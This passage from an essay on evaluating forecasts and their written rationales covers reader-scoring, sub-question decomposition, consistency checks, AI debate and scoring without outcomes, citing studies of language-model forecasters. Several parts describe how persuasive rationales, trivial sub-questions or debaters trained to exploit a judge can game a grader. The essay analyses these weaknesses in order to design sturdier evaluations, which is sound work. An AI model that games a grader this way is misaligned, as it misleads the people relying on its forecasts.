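| Reader's new probability | Expected Brier score | Writer's expected reward |
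|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.2725 | −0.0225 |

The writer does best by moving the reader to the correct probability, 90%, and does worse by pushing the reader past it. A grader who rewarded persuasion would prefer the text that moved the reader to 95%.

The reward is noisy, though. The event happens seven times in ten, and when it does, the writer who pushed the reader to 95% earns 0.25, while the honest writer earns only 0.16. It would take more than fifty independent questions like this one for the difference between their average rewards to reach two standard errors.

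*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the incentives of experts who report one after another to a supervisor. The supervisor states a new probability after each report, and each expert's pay depends on how much the report improved that probability, as measured by a logarithmic score, which is also proper. The experts have no incentive to write rationales, because a supervisor who trusts them will copy their numbers. The supervisor therefore has to announce in advance that a number without reasons won't count.

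Even then, the scheme encourages honest probabilities more than honest reasons. An expert can expect to lose money by misstating the probability, but earns the same with any rationale that fits it. Anna could cite her nine tram lines instead of her friend at city hall and lose nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding experts for the supervisor's later accuracy. If Anna hides her real source and the next expert has spoken to the same friend, the supervisor will count the friend's optimism twice, which would reduce Anna's extra reward. This neatly addresses the problem of faithfulness, but nobody has tested it on real experts.

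A related method has worked in training. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write paragraphs that help a reader answer a question. A second model read each paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers, and the reward depended on the probability assigned to the correct answer. People who read these paragraphs were much better calibrated than people who read text from a model trained only to be factual, and about as accurate or more so.

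Band and colleagues used trivia questions with known answers and told readers to ignore anything they already knew, but readers of forecasts bring their own opinions. A simulated reader may also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit, so they penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point.

The reward also depends on who reads the text. Even an excellent rationale can't help a reader whose forecast is already 70%, so a fair comparison would assign readers at random. It would also show some readers only the probability, to measure what the reasons add. The data may not be hard to collect, since the tournament raters Karvetski and colleagues studied could revise their own forecasts after rating each rationale.

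### Turning reasons into smaller forecasts

A rationale usually contains claims that resolve before the main question does. Anna named the signalling certificate as the main risk to the tram line. She could have given a 90% chance that it would arrive by 1 June, a 90% chance that the line would open on time if it did, and a 40% chance if it didn't. Her overall forecast would then be

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 85%

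The certificate forecast resolves a month before the main one. The conditional forecasts also commit Anna to an update. If 1 June passes without a certificate, her forecast should fall to about 40%. If she stays at 85% and can't point to any other news, the certificate probably mattered less to her than she wrote.

Forecasters can game this method by choosing sub-questions with obvious answers, so someone else should choose them, or the score should compare each answer with the crowd's. It also helps to hide the main question from whoever answers the sub-questions, so they can't adjust their answers to fit it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI forecaster to split a question into one to five sub-questions, which other agents forecast without knowing the main question.

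Finding sub-questions that matter is difficult. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model had to propose a sub-question that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. Its score was how far the market's price for the main question moved around the time the sub-question resolved, or zero if nobody could resolve the sub-question.

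| Source of the sub-question's timing | Average score in bits | A single price move with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 | 50% to 57% |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | 50% to 55% |
| Largest move, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 50% to 71% |

Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Scores depended heavily on how a sub-question was worded. In a market on whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre, a sub-question about an arrest scored 0.135 bits, while one that required an arrest and formal charges scored 0.002, because the charges came four days later, after the price had moved.

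Knowing the answers to useful sub-questions helps forecasters. When Dai and colleagues told other models how Claude's sub-questions had resolved, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But a price can move for unrelated reasons, so one high score for a sub-question doesn't prove that it was important.

A model may also be bad at predicting what its own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. They listed the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed, and separately asked the model to predict those questions. They then grouped questions that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the questions between the lists at random.

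The predicted questions were often vaguer ("Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?"), but asking for more specific ones closed only about a third of the gap. Questions taken from a single finished forecast came closer to chance, at 18.8% against 25.1%. The method misses considerations that all nine forecasts treated alike, even important ones. Still, it suggests that whoever writes the sub-questions should compare several of the model's forecasts instead of asking the model what matters.

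### Checking related answers against each other

Forecasts of related events have to obey the laws of probability. If a model gives the coalition's smallest party a 30% chance of quitting and the government a 60% chance of falling if that happens, its forecast for both should be 18%. If it gives 30% instead, a grader can identify the mistake before the outcome is known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten such checks. They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's probabilities. If a model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

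−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the same error matters more when probabilities are near 0% or 100%.

The researchers then compared models' violations with their Brier scores on two sets of questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

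| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities (as in the coalition example) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Consistency predicts accuracy, but all ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than a test of general knowledge did. Capable models tend to do well on everything. The check on conditional probabilities looks more useful, perhaps partly because it is harder to pass without understanding the question. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites but fails this one, because a 50% chance of one event and a 50% chance of a second given the first imply a 25% chance of both. The comparison covers only a small set of models from 2024, though, and doesn't show which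 individual forecasts are accurate.

Making forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on others, and they didn't become reliably more accurate. Simple consistency checks may also stop distinguishing between models. Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested in Prophet Arena scored very well on two such checks.

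Reasons seem to make the difference. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each of 1,587 test questions and had GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately. They then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts with their reasoning and produce better forecasts.

| Treatment of the original forecasts | Change in Brier score |
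|---|---|
| Trained model reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Trained model reads forecasts only | −2.7% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Nearest fully consistent set of numbers | −2.8% |
| Untrained model removes every contradiction | +4.0% |

The reasoning accounted for most of the gain, which is some of the best evidence that models' rationales contain information missing from their probabilities. But the reasoning included facts GPT-5.1 had found in its searches, so the gain may have come more from those facts than from the arguments. The smaller model also learned from past outcomes how to use the reasoning.

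Consistency checks can't detect a forecaster who is wrong in a consistent way. If Anna is too optimistic about every tram line, her probabilities can still add up.

### Setting one rationale against another

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Each adviser is meant to expose the other's errors, and there is some reason to expect this if Mercier and Sperber are right that people criticise others' arguments more sharply than their own.

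In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate between two AI systems. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, tended to make people more confident whether they were right or wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose obscure scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued in three short turns. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison with the single adviser is less secure because those judges started out more accurate. The percentages are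 also consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges, and with groups that size the final gap of 9 points could easily be chance.

Language-model judges did worse. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer switched answers more often than a minority with the wrong one. In mixed panels, a minority with the wrong answer switched more often. The weaker performance of model judges is an obstacle to grading rationales cheaply, since human judges are the expensive part.

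According to Carro and colleagues, debate helps most when the debaters can read a source that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training models to debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that experiments have often involved judges who lack decisive evidence.

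All of these accuracy figures come from questions with known answers. Forecasts add a difficulty because if an event has a 70% chance, both "it will happen" and "it won't" are too strong. A judge who picks a winner between these claims rewards an exaggeration. It would be better for the judge to state a probability, which researchers could score once the outcome is known, as they would any other reader's.

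### Keeping the number and the reasons apart

Explaining why something might happen makes people think it more likely, so forecasters should record a probability before writing their rationale, and readers should record their own before reading it. Carro and colleagues had their judges do this, and needed those first estimates to distinguish persuasion from prior knowledge. Grading the probability and the rationale separately also removes the incentive to choose a probability that is easy to defend. The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probability, and a grader who can't see the probability rates the rationale.

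Setting the probability before the rationale is written and hiding it from the grader takes little effort, but it doesn't make the reasons any better. A rationale written after the number is final is almost by design a post-hoc justification, so the forecaster should also save any working notes. A grader who can't see the probability also can't check whether it matches the text, which was the most useful sign of accuracy in Karvetski's composite. A second grader can check this afterwards, as long as the result doesn't affect the forecaster's reward. Some models need to reason in writing to forecast well. For those, researchers can record one probability before the reasoning and another after it.

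Ratings of the text are still useful for finding weak forecasts. Poor rationales predicted inaccuracy better than good ones predicted accuracy, so an organisation can send the lowest-rated forecasts back for review and ignore differences among the rest. If the forecasts come from a language model, it can also audit a random sample by removing the evidence that each rationale presents as decisive and rerunning the model many times to see whether the forecast changes. Rewarding high ratings requires more from the grader. Chai and colleagues rewarded high rubric scores, apparently with success, but their judge could check the agent's sources.

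### What each method costs

Few researchers have trained models against these methods, so the last column is a rough judgment.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the reader | New readers for each rationale | Until the outcome | High for the number, lower for the reasons |
| Smaller forecasts | Writing and resolving the questions | Until each part resolves | Good if someone else picks the questions |
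| Consistency checks | Many extra forecasts | None | Poor for one check, better for a varied set |
| Debate | Two advisers and a judge | None | Only as good as the judge |
| Number recorded first | Almost nothing | None | High for the number, none for the reasons |
| Screening and audits | Cheap ratings, repeated runs | None | Poor for ratings, better for random audits |

An organisation could combine several of these methods. Recording numbers first takes little enough effort to do every time, while scoring readers makes most sense for a sample of questions that resolve soon.

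### Advice that never resolves

The methods without a delay can all be used on strategic advice, though they test different things. Consistency checks work well for this. By Elena's own figures, a minister who thinks revealing secrets is 40% as bad as an arms race should sign the treaty, and one who thinks it is 80% as bad should refuse. If she tells both to sign, her stated reasons don't explain her advice. Paleka and colleagues mention a similar check for whether an adviser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

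Another check is whether a forecaster's probability moves in a predictable direction as they reason. A rational forecaster can't predict that direction, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this principle to language models to detect reasoning that entrenches a model's first opinion. Because the method doesn't need a right answer, it covers arguments about values from an online forum as well as forecasting questions.

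Debate seems natural for advice, since ministers often hear two sides. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study how to pick a winner when two advisers argue for different courses of action. They assume that the facts limit which arguments each adviser can make. That assumption fails if a fluent model invents evidence and no one checks its claims. Speaking order can also matter. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

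Scoring the reader requires an outcome or a substitute for one. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose scoring most forecasters against the market's final forecast, which can draw on all the earlier reports. The market closes at a random moment, so nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be last. *Tell Me Why* extends the idea to rationales by rewarding each rationale for moving the reader towards the reader's eventual belief.

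The substitute can reward a misleading rationale. Suppose one moves the reader from 50% to 95%, and nobody corrects it. If the true chance is 70%, the writer would expect to lose about 0.02 when graded against real outcomes, but gains (0.50 − 0.95)², or about 0.20, when graded against the reader's final belief. The method therefore relies on later advisers who know more and are willing to disagree.

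There is a little evidence that substitutes for scoring people on the truth can work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment on reciprocal scoring, which scores people by their agreement with another group. People scored this way were only slightly less accurate than people scored on the truth, and the difference could be due to chance. They also worked as long and consulted as many sources. But the review notes that the experiment didn't use the method in its pure form. Two groups in a ministry where everyone has read the same briefing could also easily agree on the same mistake.

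Breaking the advice into smaller forecasts is slower but safer, because real events determine the score. It would test Elena's claims about inspectors and ratification, but not whether avoiding an arms race is worth the secrets. Reber and colleagues leave open how to find the points a plan or report depends on when repeated answers give no single number to compare.
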